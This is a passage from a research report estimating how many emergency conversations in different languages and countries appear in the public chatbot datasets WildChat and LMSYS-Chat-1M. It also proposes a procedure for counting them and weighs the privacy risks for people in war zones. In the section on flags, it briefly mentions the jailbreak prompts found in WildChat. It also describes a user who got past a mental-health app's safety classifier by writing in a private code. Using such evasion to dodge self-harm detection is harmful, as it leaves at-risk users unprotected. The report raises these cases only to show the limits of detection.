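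ROAST's totals suggest that country labels are often a poor guide to who is writing. The agency counts 17,594 conversations labelled Japan, but Japanese is not among the ten most common languages, so it has at most 6,752 opening messages. Some people in Japan write in English or Chinese, and the language detector makes mistakes. People in China who reached the chatbot through servers in Japan would also produce this pattern.

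The agency's list also shows that the nine-place table published in *WildChat* does not reliably rank places by number of conversations. India is ninth in ROAST's count, with 16,671 conversations, but is missing from the table. Canada is tenth, with 16,392 (2.0%), so no country outside ROAST's top ten, including Ukraine, Iran and Sudan, can have a larger share of the open first release.

Browser settings could correct some of these errors. WildChat includes each request's header, which lists the languages the user's browser accepts. A VPN normally leaves these settings unchanged, so a browser set to Iranian Persian would be a further clue, though not proof, that a conversation labelled as coming from the Netherlands came from Iran. The browser's language could also help correct a wrong or missing language label for conversations in Haitian Creole or Amharic.

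Shared connections cause a different problem, mostly when researchers clean the released data. Hicke and Tomlinson used a filter to exclude shared networks and addresses with more than 161 conversations. It removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the release. Much of the removed traffic was probably automated. However, mobile operators often put many customers behind one address, so some of the conversations may have come from ordinary people on their phones.

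Language detection errors can also make this filter remove single users. If the man in Port-au-Prince wrote several short messages in Haitian Creole over a few weeks, the detector might label them French, Maori, Yoruba and Esperanto. Four languages at one address exceeds the filter's limit of three, so the filter would treat his address as a shared network and exclude all his conversations.

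## How many emergency conversations each language can contribute

Mislabelling and filtering do the most damage in languages that had few emergency conversations to begin with. The number a researcher can expect to find in a language is the product of four quantities:

expected emergency conversations = N × s × r × f

| Term | Meaning | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| N | Conversations collected | About 4.8 million for WildChat-4.8M; for LMSYS-Chat-1M, only the million released |
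| s | The language's share of them | Known for the largest languages, mostly by turn |
| r | The share of conversations in that language that are emergencies | Unknown |
| f | The fraction of those emergencies that survive filtering and that the researcher then recognises | Unknown |

An error in any term changes the result by the same factor. If half the emergencies remain after filtering and the researcher recognises half of those, f is 0.25, and the researcher needs four times as many conversations to find the same number of cases than if f were 1.

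### A worked example

Nobody has measured r, so the calculation needs a stand-in. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for self-harm, or 0.086%. This count includes only released conversations that one tool flagged, so it already reflects some of the losses in f and is best treated as a stand-in for r and f together.

| Language | Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M (estimated) | Expected cases at 0.086% | Chance of no cases |
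|---|---|---|---|
| English | 780,000 | 673 | About 0% |
| Russian | 27,700 | 24 | About 0% |
| Chinese | 24,600 | 21 | About 0% |
| Spanish | 23,800 | 21 | About 0% |
| German | 15,400 | 13 | About 0% |
| French | 15,200 | 13 | About 0% |
| A language with 0.1% of the dataset | 1,000 | 0.86 | 42% |
| A language with 0.01% of the dataset | 100 | 0.09 | 92% |

The estimates assume that a language's share of conversations equals its share of turns, and that the rate is the same in every language.

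A researcher who wants to compare languages needs perhaps 30 cases in each, and even a count of 30 has a 95% range of about 20 to 43 from chance alone. At the stand-in rate, 30 cases require about 35,000 conversations, and English is the only language in the table with that many. Portuguese might also have enough. It isn't in the table because it isn't included in the published shares by turn, but Zheng and colleagues rank it second and chart the number of conversations in each of the 25 most common languages.

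For languages outside those 25, even the number of conversations is a guess, and a small sample does little to narrow it. The sample of 600 in *Whose Facts Count* contained one Arabic conversation. Based on that alone, the whole dataset could contain anywhere from about 40 to about 9,000 Arabic conversations, which would mean between zero and eight expected cases.

If someone reads all 1,000 conversations in a small language and finds no emergency, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.3%, more than three times the stand-in rate. At a true rate of 0.3%, the chance of finding none would still be about 5% (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases examined. Finding no emergencies in 1,000 conversations can't show that speakers of the language never take emergencies to a chatbot, or even that they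 do so less often than English speakers.

Other stand-ins give different answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With two user messages per conversation, the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, that would be at most 0.1% of conversations. The same page estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but using that figure in the formula would require knowing how many conversations each user had. OpenAI doesn't break down either figure by language.

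In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1%. The rate in a general dataset is presumably much lower.

All these rates concern suicide and self-harm. There seems to be no comparable figure for medical emergencies, disasters or war, so the table can't be used to estimate how many people asked about a seizure or an air raid.

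### Why a flag is not an emergency

The 863 flagged conversations include some in which nobody was in danger, and the tool missed others in which somebody was. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as flagged if the tool flags any message in it, including the chatbot's. A conversation could therefore be flagged because the chatbot wrote a story in which a character cuts herself, even if the user's request was harmless.

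One writer can produce many such flags. Gupta and colleagues describe a WildChat user who revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations, and others who asked for new versions of one story for months. If the time-travel story had included a suicide attempt, each of those conversations could have been counted as a separate emergency.

Some people also try to provoke the model. *WildChat* identified seven common jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions, that appear 9,845 times in the dataset. Most seem intended to produce sexual content, but people also test whether a chatbot will describe methods of self-harm. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues count every conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak attempt, even if the user is writing that they will kill themselves tonight. The published totals therefore don't separate tests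 of the chatbot from real distress.

The number of missed cases is also unknown, though it could be large. The two moderation filters in *WildChat* agreed on only about 36% of the user messages that either one flagged. Hand checks showed that most of the messages flagged by only one filter were flagged correctly, so each filter had missed many that the other caught. Most of this content was sexual, and the miss rate for self-harm may be different. Some messages would get past almost any filter. One Ash user set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, and the app's safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in the code.

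Better software reduces these errors, but false alarms remain a problem when real cases are rare. Stamatis and colleagues tested a language model as a judge on the 600 conversations that clinicians had read. It found all six real cases and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. If 0.086% of conversations in a general dataset were real cases, the same judge searching 100,000 conversations would find about 86 real cases and raise about 840 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The judge could also be less accurate than this, since six cases are too few to show that it rarely misses one, and the clinicians' sample came from an English-language setting where people expect to talk about their mental health.

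### Whether emergencies follow the overall language mix

The worked example uses the same emergency rate for every language. That would be wrong if bilingual people wrote code and job applications in English but switched to their first language when a child fell ill.

The best evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of donated chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its 1,252 participants contributed 202,590 conversations dating from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model labeled each user message as asking for information or advice, requesting a task, or expressing emotions and reflections. Each conversation received the most common label among its user messages.

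The researchers ran a language detector on the users' messages. The detector often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, so they recorded only whether each conversation was in the main language of ChatGPT use in its country. That language was Portuguese in Brazil and English in the other three countries.

| Country | Participants | Conversations | Task requests in the main language | Expressive conversations in the main language | Gap (percentage points) |
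|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 88.6% | 68.7% | 19.9 |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 96.2% | 85.4% | 10.8 |
| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 85.2% | 76.3% | 8.9 |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 86.7% | 73.9% | 12.8 |

In all four countries, people used the main language less often when expressing something than when requesting a task, with questions in between. In India, 31.3% of expressive conversations were in a language other than English, compared with 11.4% of task requests.

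The researchers found that topic, rather than people changing language when they become emotional, explains most of the language gap between expressive and other conversations. When they compared the two groups within the 15 topics that had the most expressive conversations in each country, the median gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points. For health and wellness in India, 68.2% of expressive conversations and 68.9% of the others were in English. The gap stayed large for a few topics. Conversations in India about emotional struggles and self-worth were 70.8% English when expressive and 80.7% otherwise, and casual greetings in Nigeria were 50.6% English when expressive and 90.2% otherwise.

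For counting emergencies, it doesn't matter much whether the topic or the emotion changes which language people use, because emergencies are concentrated in certain topics. A question about a child's seizure is a health question, and about 31% of health conversations in India are non-English, whether or not the user expresses any feeling. If emergencies have the same language mix as health conversations, about 31 of every 100 Indian emergencies would be in a language other than English, but a researcher who predicted the mix from task requests would expect only 11.

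WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain a lot of programming and writing, so their overall language shares probably understate the share of emergencies in local languages. Even after correcting for this, a language with few conversations would contribute very few emergencies. Multiplying the stand-in rate by 2.7, the ratio of 31 to 11.4, raises the expected number in 1,000 conversations from 0.86 to about 2.3, which still leaves about a one in ten chance of finding none.

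The study did not look for emergencies, so this remains an inference. Its "health and wellness" topic presumably includes a lot of diet and skin care. The model also applied the expressive label too broadly. One researcher labelled 194 conversations by hand and agreed with only 35% of the model's expressive labels. The other conversations it had labelled expressive were mostly requests that included some personal detail. This weakens claims about emotion more than the comparison with emergencies, because a call for help tends to take the same form. The researcher who read 400 of the expressive conversations found a request in nearly all of them. In one, a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does.

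The participants were mostly comfortable in English, so the non-English share among all chatbot users in India or Pakistan is probably higher than in the table.

Expressive conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth of the total over the three years. Among people with long histories, the share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023, before most of this growth. If people became more willing to talk to a chatbot about personal trouble, a rate from 2023 would be too low for today's conversations, perhaps especially in local languages.

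### A few heavy users

The calculations so far treat each conversation as a separate chance of an emergency. But emergencies happen to people, and some people have many more conversations than others. In the donated histories, a quarter of participants had 15 or fewer conversations and another quarter had 193 or more.

WildChat is even more uneven. The 3,099 busy or shared addresses that Hicke and Tomlinson removed from WildChat-4.8M accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 each. The remaining 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each.

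One busy address has little effect on the figures for English but can distort those for a language with few conversations. In a language with 1,000 conversations, an address with 160 would pass the filter that Hicke and Tomlinson used and supply 16% of the total. If it belongs to a student who translates homework, emergencies in that language will seem rarer than they are. If it belongs to a suicidal person who returns every night, that person's conversations could amount to more than a hundred times the number of emergency conversations expected for the whole language.

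Heavy users also make an empty search less informative. Suppose the 1,000 conversations came from 100 people, none of whom had an emergency. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% of people on the true rate, a much weaker result than 0.3% of conversations.

The most extreme case is automated prompts, such as the Vietnamese question-and-answer template. Its 21,045 conversations would add 18 expected emergencies to the formula's estimate, although no person in danger wrote any of them. Templates also appear in the earlier data. The second most common one in WildChat-4.8M, which writes prompts for the image generator Midjourney, was in use before the spikes that began in September 2024. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on training a model to imitate users, reports that one template appeared in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

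WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, so researchers can see whether the conversations in a language came from many addresses or only a few. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from about 210,000 IP addresses, but its records do not include them, so nobody outside the group that collected it can tell whether 20 flagged conversations in Russian came from 20 people or one.

### A procedure for counting

A team could produce the missing table of emergencies by language and country in a few months, without a new dataset, by following these steps.

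1. Obtain the restricted version of WildChat-4.8M, because the open one omits conversations that the moderation filters flagged. Then remove exact copies. In the open version, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found that this step alone reduced 3,199,860 conversations to 2,869,082.

2. Remove automated prompts, but keep one copy of any short repeated message, since a frightened person may paste the same plea several times. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) searched for 120-character passages that recurred across a user's messages and removed 5,777 scripted accounts from the first release of WildChat, leaving 92,557 users. It then kept only the 16,573 with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages. That makes sense for a study of personal preferences, but a count of emergencies should skip it, because someone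 may open the chatbot once in their life, during the emergency.

3. Assign the language again from the user's own messages, with software that covers languages such as Amharic, Burmese and Haitian Creole. Record mixed languages and Latin-letter spellings of Arabic, Hindi or Urdu separately instead of forcing them into one label.

4. Have a language model read each whole conversation in the original language and pass on anything that might be an emergency. It should run several times, and one positive result should be enough. This produces many false alarms. When the Ash team used such a rule in September 2025, clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 231 of the 276 conversations they reviewed. With a stricter rule in December, the number was 33 of 68. The looser rule suits a count better, because reviewers can discard a false alarm but will never see a case that the model has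 dropped.

5. Write down what counts before anyone starts reviewing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a useful rule for suicide. It includes explicit present or future intent and excludes past intent, figures of speech, song lyrics and documents addressed to someone else. A general count would have to relax two parts of it. The rule covers only harm to the user, which would exclude the man whose mother has collapsed in another country, and a pasted document may be a doctor's note that a refugee urgently needs translated.

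6. Give every candidate to two native speakers who know the region, with a clinician available for medical and mental-health cases and a third reviewer to settle disagreements. Translation is a poor substitute, because it can turn an idiom into a threat or a threat into an idiom. On Ash, two reviewers agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third psychologist decided the other 11.

7. Test the model separately in each language. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tried out the definitions for one of its studies on WildChat and required more than 80% agreement between people and the model. It also changed its design after the first sample turned up a large share of content-creation requests. For emergencies, overall agreement is a bad test. If one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, a model that never flags anything will agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time.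 The team should report how many known emergencies the model finds and how many of its flags are real.

8. Have the native speakers also read a random sample of conversations that the model did not flag. In a language with 30,000 conversations, finding no emergency in a sample of 1,000 would still leave room for about 90 missed ones. In a language with only one or two thousand conversations, they should simply read them all.

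For each language and country, the table should list the number of conversations examined, the number of distinct addresses, the confirmed emergencies and the uncertainty. It should also list the country where the danger is, if the text reveals it. An entry of "0 of 1,000, at most 0.3%" is much more useful than a blank. Very small counts need some protection, because a single suicidal Tigrinya speaker in a named country might be identifiable. The team could publish "fewer than five" instead.

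The same reviewers could apply the procedure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, though only by language. The donated histories may be a better source for India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The text of these histories will not be public, but the researchers plan to give academics access to part of it. Because each history belongs to a known participant, a team could count people in emergencies as well as emergency conversations.

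## Whether places with wars or weak emergency services appear

Countries at war can appear in the public datasets. Russia, for example, has the second-largest share in WildChat's published table of places. But nobody has published counts for Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar and most other countries with recent wars, so each could have thousands of conversations in the dataset or almost none.

### Countries

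Two organisations produce most of the death counts below. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in its data, which go back to 1946, and about 244,600 deaths from organised violence, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). ACLED's *Conflict Index* uses reports of individual incidents to rank countries by deaths, danger to civilians, the spread of the violence and the number of armed groups.

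ACLED's figures for Ukraine, Palestine and Myanmar appear in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine world's deadliest conflict in 2025 as intensified fighting becomes new normal* (2025). The figure for Sudan comes from UCDP's *Government of Sudan*, and the higher one for Haiti comes from Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona. bb.lv's *The Deadliest Wars of 2025* (2025), a news item about ACLED's data, gives only a ranking for the Democratic Republic of Congo. The figures for Pakistan, Nigeria and Yemen are forecasts of battle deaths in 2026 from a conflict prediction model, published by ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service.

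| Country | Deaths in 2025, unless marked as a forecast | Share of WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Same war as Ukraine | 15.55% |
| Ukraine | About 78,000, including soldiers on both sides | Not published |
| Palestine | About 18,350 | Not published |
| Myanmar | About 15,100 | Not published |
| Sudan | Over 12,000 in fighting over the government | Not published |
| Syria | Over 9,000 | Not published |
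| Haiti | Over 4,500, or around 9,000 | Not published |
| DR Congo | Among the ten deadliest conflicts | Not published |
| Pakistan | 2,000 (forecast for 2026) | Not published |
| Nigeria | 1,900 (forecast for 2026) | Not published |
| Yemen | 1,300 (forecast for 2026) | Not published |

ROAST's ranking implies that no country marked "Not published" has more than 16,392 conversations in the open version of WildChat's first release. At the stand-in rate of 0.086%, a country with that many would contribute about 14 cases. Sudan, Yemen and Haiti probably have far fewer conversations.

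Australia has a published total because Ma and colleagues, who work in Sydney, wanted to study it. They filtered WildChat-4.8M by the country field, and the same filter would work for Sudan.

Deaths are a rough measure of how many people might need a chatbot in an emergency. UCDP counts massacres of civilians separately, so the Sudanese figure excludes the mass killings in the city of El Fasher. Uppsala University describes those killings as the main reason that deaths from violence against civilians reached their highest level in more than 30 years. In ACLED's ranking, which takes danger to civilians into account, Haiti is eighth and Ukraine is outside the top ten, although far more people died in Ukraine.

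Death tolls are also a poor measure of emergency services. A woman who bleeds heavily after giving birth in a Nigerian village without an ambulance may be in as much danger as someone under shelling, but she wouldn't be counted in a conflict dataset. To find places where a chatbot might be the only help, researchers would have to compare WildChat's country labels with ambulance coverage, travel times to a hospital, and deaths.

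Displacement makes the country labels harder to use. According to Ali and colleagues, war and persecution had displaced 117.8 million people by 2025, 68.7 million of them within their own countries. The war in Sudan has displaced 9.3 million people inside the country and driven 4.3 million abroad. Those abroad, nearly a third of displaced Sudanese, would appear under another country's label if they used WildChat.

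Nigeria and Pakistan are better documented than the other places in the table because people there donated more than 73,000 conversations to the study of ChatGPT histories. But *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same histories, notes that the researchers did not balance the sample between cities and the countryside. The participants do paid online work, and ACLED locates Pakistan's worsening insurgencies in outlying regions, so the histories probably include few people from the areas where the fighting is worst.

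### Dates

Some emergencies are missing because they happened outside the periods the datasets cover. WildChat-4.8M covers 9 April 2023 to 31 July 2025, and LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only April to August 2023.

| Event | Date | Within WildChat-4.8M? | Within LMSYS-Chat-1M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods in Pakistan | 2022 | No | No |
| Earthquake in Türkiye | February 2023 | No | No |
| War in Sudan | From 15 April 2023 | Yes | First months only |
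| Earthquake in Morocco | September 2023 | Yes | No |
| Floods in Derna, Libya | September 2023 | Yes | No |
| Earthquake in Myanmar | March 2025 | Yes | No |
| India–Pakistan fighting | May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Israel–Iran war | June 2025 | Yes | No |
| Fall of El Fasher, Sudan | October 2025 | No | No |
| War on Iran | From February 2026 | No | No |
| Earthquakes in Venezuela, cyclones in Madagascar | 2026 | No | No |

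The war in Sudan began six days after WildChat started collecting conversations, so the dataset could contain messages from more than two years of the war. The dataset ends before the fall of El Fasher, so a search for Darfur would find no messages from the time of the worst killing there. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that the city had fallen by 28 October 2025.

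WildChat's collection period also includes only one of two recent wars in Iran. The June 2025 war with Israel, which Business Report (2026) lists among that year's conflicts, fell within the dataset's last two months. The war that began in February 2026, which Rustad (2026) treats in *Conflict Trends* as part of a wider regional escalation, started after collection ended, so a lack of messages about it is not evidence that Iranians did not ask chatbots for help.

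Coverage is uneven even within these dates. *WildChat* reports that the GPT-4 chatbot had no traffic from July to October 2023 because its makers had suspended it for lack of money, so people could reach only the GPT-3.5 version during the disasters in Morocco and Libya. The Myanmar earthquake and the two conflicts of 2025 fall in months when large numbers of automated prompts entered the dataset, so a real plea would be hard to find without first filtering those prompts out.

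The chatbots were also out of date. For most of the first release, GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, according to Ai2, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Sudan. A person in Khartoum who asked which hospitals were open could have received a prewar list. People who got such answers may have stopped using the chatbots, which would make emergencies in new wars rarer in the data.

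*WildChat-4.8M-Full* records when each chatbot reply arrived, so a researcher could read every message written in Burmese script or sent from an IP address in Myanmar during the week after the Myanmar earthquake. Finding a request for help would prove that such conversations exist, but finding none would prove little, because the earthquake may have cut the electricity or internet for the people who most needed to ask.

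### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

The 2026 study by Ali and colleagues is a rare look at how people use chatbots during a war. It covers the Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 700 volunteer groups whose over 26,000 members run community kitchens, support hospitals and shelter displaced people. The "rooms" were originally WhatsApp group chats.

The researchers first ran a survey in Arabic. A team member who belongs to the network sent it to contacts, who passed it on, and some volunteers with an internet connection helped colleagues without one in person. Most of the 89 respondents had worked in the network for more than a year. In August and September 2026, the researchers then interviewed 15 volunteers online, nine who used generative AI in their relief work and six who did not.

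Of the 89 respondents, 49 (55.1%) said they used generative AI in this work, 30 said they did not, and 10 were unsure. All 89 also rated a series of statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Generative AI is useful in fast-paced relief work | 65.2% |
| I have reliable access to a device | 55.1% |
| I can charge my device when I need to | 47.2% |
| My internet connection is stable enough | 44.9% |
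| Generative AI understands local words, places and context in Sudan | 49.4% |
| Its answers are worse in Arabic or local dialects than in English | 49.4% |
| Its information is usually accurate | 41.6% |
| I worry about exposing sensitive information | 50.6% |

More respondents used generative AI than had a stable enough connection for it. The survey spread through people who were mostly online, so access in the rest of Sudan is probably worse. A national figure for internet use would not show much of this, because someone can count as an internet user and still have no signal or a flat battery when a shell hits their house. Connections can also fail across a whole country at once. In March 2024, while WildChat was still collecting conversations, Amnesty International warned that an internet shutdown in Sudan was threatening emergency services.

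Almost none of this use could have reached a public dataset. Of the 49 users, 32 used ChatGPT, 27 Gemini and 12 Claude, and 43 used their own phones. Conversations in those companies' ordinary apps do not enter WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. A few respondents named another tool or did not know the name of theirs, so someone may have used one of the two research sites that collected these datasets, though this is unlikely.

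A search of only English conversations would also miss at least half of the 49 volunteers, because 26 wrote mainly in Arabic. Another 21 wrote in both Arabic and English, and only one wrote mainly in English.

Most of the volunteers' conversations probably would not count as emergency conversations. The most common tasks were translation, data analysis and writing for social media. A report to a donor about a community kitchen mentions the war, but nobody's safety is likely to depend on the chatbot's answer within days. The 55.1% figure therefore shows that people in a war use chatbots, but it would greatly overstate how often they ask for urgent help.

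In an interview, a volunteer in Khartoum who works on food and supplies described a hypothetical case among people sheltering from the fighting, in which a girl has a seizure, no doctor is nearby, and taking her to one would put her life at risk. The volunteer said "the quickest thing" would be to use generative AI. The study does not report that anyone used a chatbot to treat a seizure.

The same volunteer had used chatbots for real problems in the shelters, where some people were too frightened to eat or drink and children could hear gunfire. The chatbots suggested activities for the children and ways to move people away from the noisiest areas. A person who refuses water is in danger within days, so some of these conversations may have involved emergencies.

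Another volunteer was checking the solar panels of a dialysis centre without a measuring tape or a colleague, and because of the war he did not expect to be able to return. He sent photographs to Gemini, which assessed whether shadows would fall on the panels. The engineer in charge later said he had already accounted for the shadows. A search for medical emergencies would probably miss this conversation because it was about shadows, even though dialysis patients depend on a power supply.

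A medical relief volunteer who had worked on the front line said that in that period "having a phone was itself a crime". Armed men could search a phone and treat a message or a search history as support for the other side, which could lead to detention or death. He left his phone at the hospital or hid it, and he did not have it with him when he was arrested. He said that he was not thinking about AI at the time. A person treating the wounded has obvious questions for a chatbot, but the danger of having a phone gave him good reason not to ask them.

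Everyday barriers also keep people from using chatbots. Of the 30 non-users, eight did not know how to use generative AI, seven distrusted its answers, and five cited an unreliable connection. Only 39.3% of all respondents agreed that their groups could afford the cost. A volunteer from North Darfur said that many people near the border with Chad need Arabic explained to them in their own language. People there may need someone to translate for them before they can describe an emergency to a chatbot.

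Volunteers also shared accounts, and those with better internet connections did tasks for the rest. One user might therefore send a message on behalf of several people who have no connection. A dataset would record only that user, who may be in a safer city than the people who need help.

The study does not represent the whole network, let alone Sudan, and its interviews include fewer people from Darfur and Kordofan than its survey does. The researchers relied mostly on what volunteers told them. They worked in 2026, a year after WildChat ended, so the 55.1% can't be applied to the period the dataset covers. Still, the study shows that more than half of a group of people working in a war zone can use chatbots while leaving little or nothing in the public record.

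Many deaths in Sudan have also gone unrecorded. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that 61,000 people died in Khartoum state from all causes in the first 14 months of the war, over 26,000 of them from violence. ACLED had recorded fewer violent deaths than that in the entire country, because it includes a death only when someone reports it as the immediate result of a specific incident. According to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA (2025), the estimate implies that more than 90% of the deaths in Khartoum state went unrecorded. Even more conditions must be met for an emergency to appear in a chatbot dataset, since someone has to find a particular website and use it.

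### Whether to collect more

There is a strong case for collecting more conversations, because researchers who want to test a chatbot's answers for people in Darfur or Port-au-Prince have to guess what those people would ask and how they would word it. *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the least is known about the places where use is growing fastest.

A record of someone's emergency could reach the people who caused it. Suppose a woman in South Darfur tells the WildChat chatbot that she is hiding a wounded man and asks how to clean a bullet wound. The released record would include the state she lives in, the time of each reply, her hashed internet address, and a header that shows her browser, operating system and preferred languages. *WildChat* warns that researchers could use the hash and the header to link one person's conversations, and that headers rarely change. If another conversation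 mentions her work or her street, a reader could link it to this one.

The risk of someone recognising a writer is greatest in places with the least data. A conversation from California is one of many thousands, but if only 30 come from South Darfur, someone who knows the area may need only one or two details to recognise the writer. Removing names would not be enough. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer where a person lives from the context of a text after obvious identifiers are removed.

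Consent is also weaker in an emergency. The woman might click through two notices without reading them because the man is bleeding, and the man has not agreed to anything. If she later wants the conversation deleted, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* tells her to contact one of the makers with its identifier, a reason, and any evidence that she wrote it. She had no account, so she would first have to find her conversation among millions. Deleting it would not remove the copies others had already downloaded.

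Open logging, in which a free chatbot records and publishes what people write, seems a poor choice for an active war zone. Its great advantage is that anyone can check the results, but an armed group can also read the data. Restricting access would reduce this risk, though the record would still contain more information than anyone needs to study a question about a wound.

Data donation lets people decide after an emergency whether to share their conversations. In the study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a program on the participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. The chat histories also came from ChatGPT accounts that participants already used, which would help in Sudan, where volunteers work in commercial apps.

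Participants had to export their complete history, which could be dangerous in a war because the export puts years of conversations into one file on a phone that soldiers may search at a checkpoint. Payment is also a problem, because a displaced family may find it hard to refuse a fee that would be fair for an hour's work in a peaceful city, even if they think sharing their history is unsafe. Donation is more suitable for refugees who have reached a safe country, provided they can leave out individual conversations and their relatives at home cannot be identified.

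A third option is to let a local organisation decide what researchers may collect, who can see it and what must stay private. The Sudan study is a partial example. Two members of the research team belong to the network, and the researchers checked whether a participant's location, role and experience could together identify them. The researchers also paid for internet access where needed, kept the recordings private and let people withdraw after the interview.

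All but one of the volunteers who could have shared their screens during the interviews declined because of security and privacy concerns, even though they had already agreed to talk to a team that included members of their own network. If they would not show a researcher their chatbot for a few minutes, few of them are likely to hand over their logs.

Local control also has risks. An armed group could pressure an organisation that holds the files, and volunteers from one area may not be able to judge what is safe in another. The researchers used GPT-6 to help translate and analyse the interviews, although many participants worried about giving such systems sensitive information. The researchers removed identifying details first, turned off data sharing for model training and told participants beforehand.

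For now, the safest way to improve representation is probably to collect questions instead of conversations. Local volunteers could write, in their own languages, questions they have needed to ask or would ask in an emergency, changing the places and people. The question about the seizure in the Khartoum shelter is an existing example. These questions could not show how often emergencies happen, but researchers could use them to test chatbots without publishing anyone's real request for help.

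OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could show how often emergencies occur by publishing counts by language and region, with very small numbers hidden. They already hold the conversations from the apps that Sudanese volunteers use. Publishing counts would put people in much less danger than releasing another open dataset. Researchers could also use the existing WildChat files to produce counts for Sudan, Myanmar and Haiti without collecting new messages.

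## How a gap in the datasets could change a model's behaviour

A gap in WildChat can affect someone in an emergency only if developers use the dataset to build or test the chatbot that person asks for help. Developers use public conversations to fine-tune models, train safety classifiers and supply test questions. Each use could leave a chatbot less prepared for the languages and regions missing from the data, though other causes could produce the same weakness.

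Suppose a woman in Kano, in northern Nigeria, writes to a chatbot in Hausa that her sister has swallowed pesticide to kill herself. A good reply would treat the message as urgent, explain what to do in the next few minutes and name help available in Kano.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a developer gives a trained model a message and a reply, then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write that reply to similar messages. Over thousands of conversations, the model learns habits as well as facts. If most replies about poisoning say to call 911, the model becomes more likely to tell the woman in Kano to call 911. The training conversations may never mention a country, so nothing in them links the number to the United States.

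WildChat masks phone numbers, which should weaken this effect. Ten-digit American hotline numbers have probably been replaced with placeholders in the released text. Short numbers such as 911 or 988, the US suicide and crisis line, look less like phone numbers and may not have been masked.

The makers of both datasets showed early on that such conversations can turn a raw model into a usable chatbot. *WildChat* describes WildLlama, a version of Meta's Llama-2 7B trained on the conversations collected up to 16 July 2023. Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on two small parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained HighQuality-7B on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and used users' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models for training Upvote-7B.

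| Model | MT-bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, before fine-tuning | 3.95 |
| Upvote-7B | 5.86 |
| HighQuality-7B | 6.03 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, Meta's own version | 6.26 or 6.27 |
| WildLlama | 6.35 |

MT-bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. It has no category for emergencies, so the scores show only that training on a few tens of thousands of conversations can greatly change how a model answers. Zheng and colleagues also warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain some of the test's questions.

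Those models are long out of date, but developers still train on WildChat. One well-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. Its Instruct models answer directly, while its Think models write out their reasoning first. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the training prompts.

| Model and training stage | WildChat prompts | All prompts | WildChat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 302,406 | 2,152,112 | 14.1% |
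| Instruct, preference training | 30,248 | 259,922 | 11.6% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 18,761 | 171,950 | 10.9% |
| Think 7B, fine-tuning | 83,054 | 2,268,468 | 3.7% |
| Think, preference training | 40,701 | 200,000 | 20.4% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7,129 | 104,869 | 6.8% |

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and receives a score for each.

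Other researchers have reused these prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe, including the 302,406 WildChat examples, and *WildTrace* (2026) trains a model on the full Instruct fine-tuning set.

Ai2 also tested what WildChat contributes by fine-tuning an earlier Olmo model on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then repeating the training with WildChat added. The score on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of chat replies, rose from 5.8 to 19.2. No other dataset that Ai2 added raised it above 6.8. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed. WildChat therefore seems to affect mainly a model's conversational replies, which is also where an assumption about the user's country would appear.

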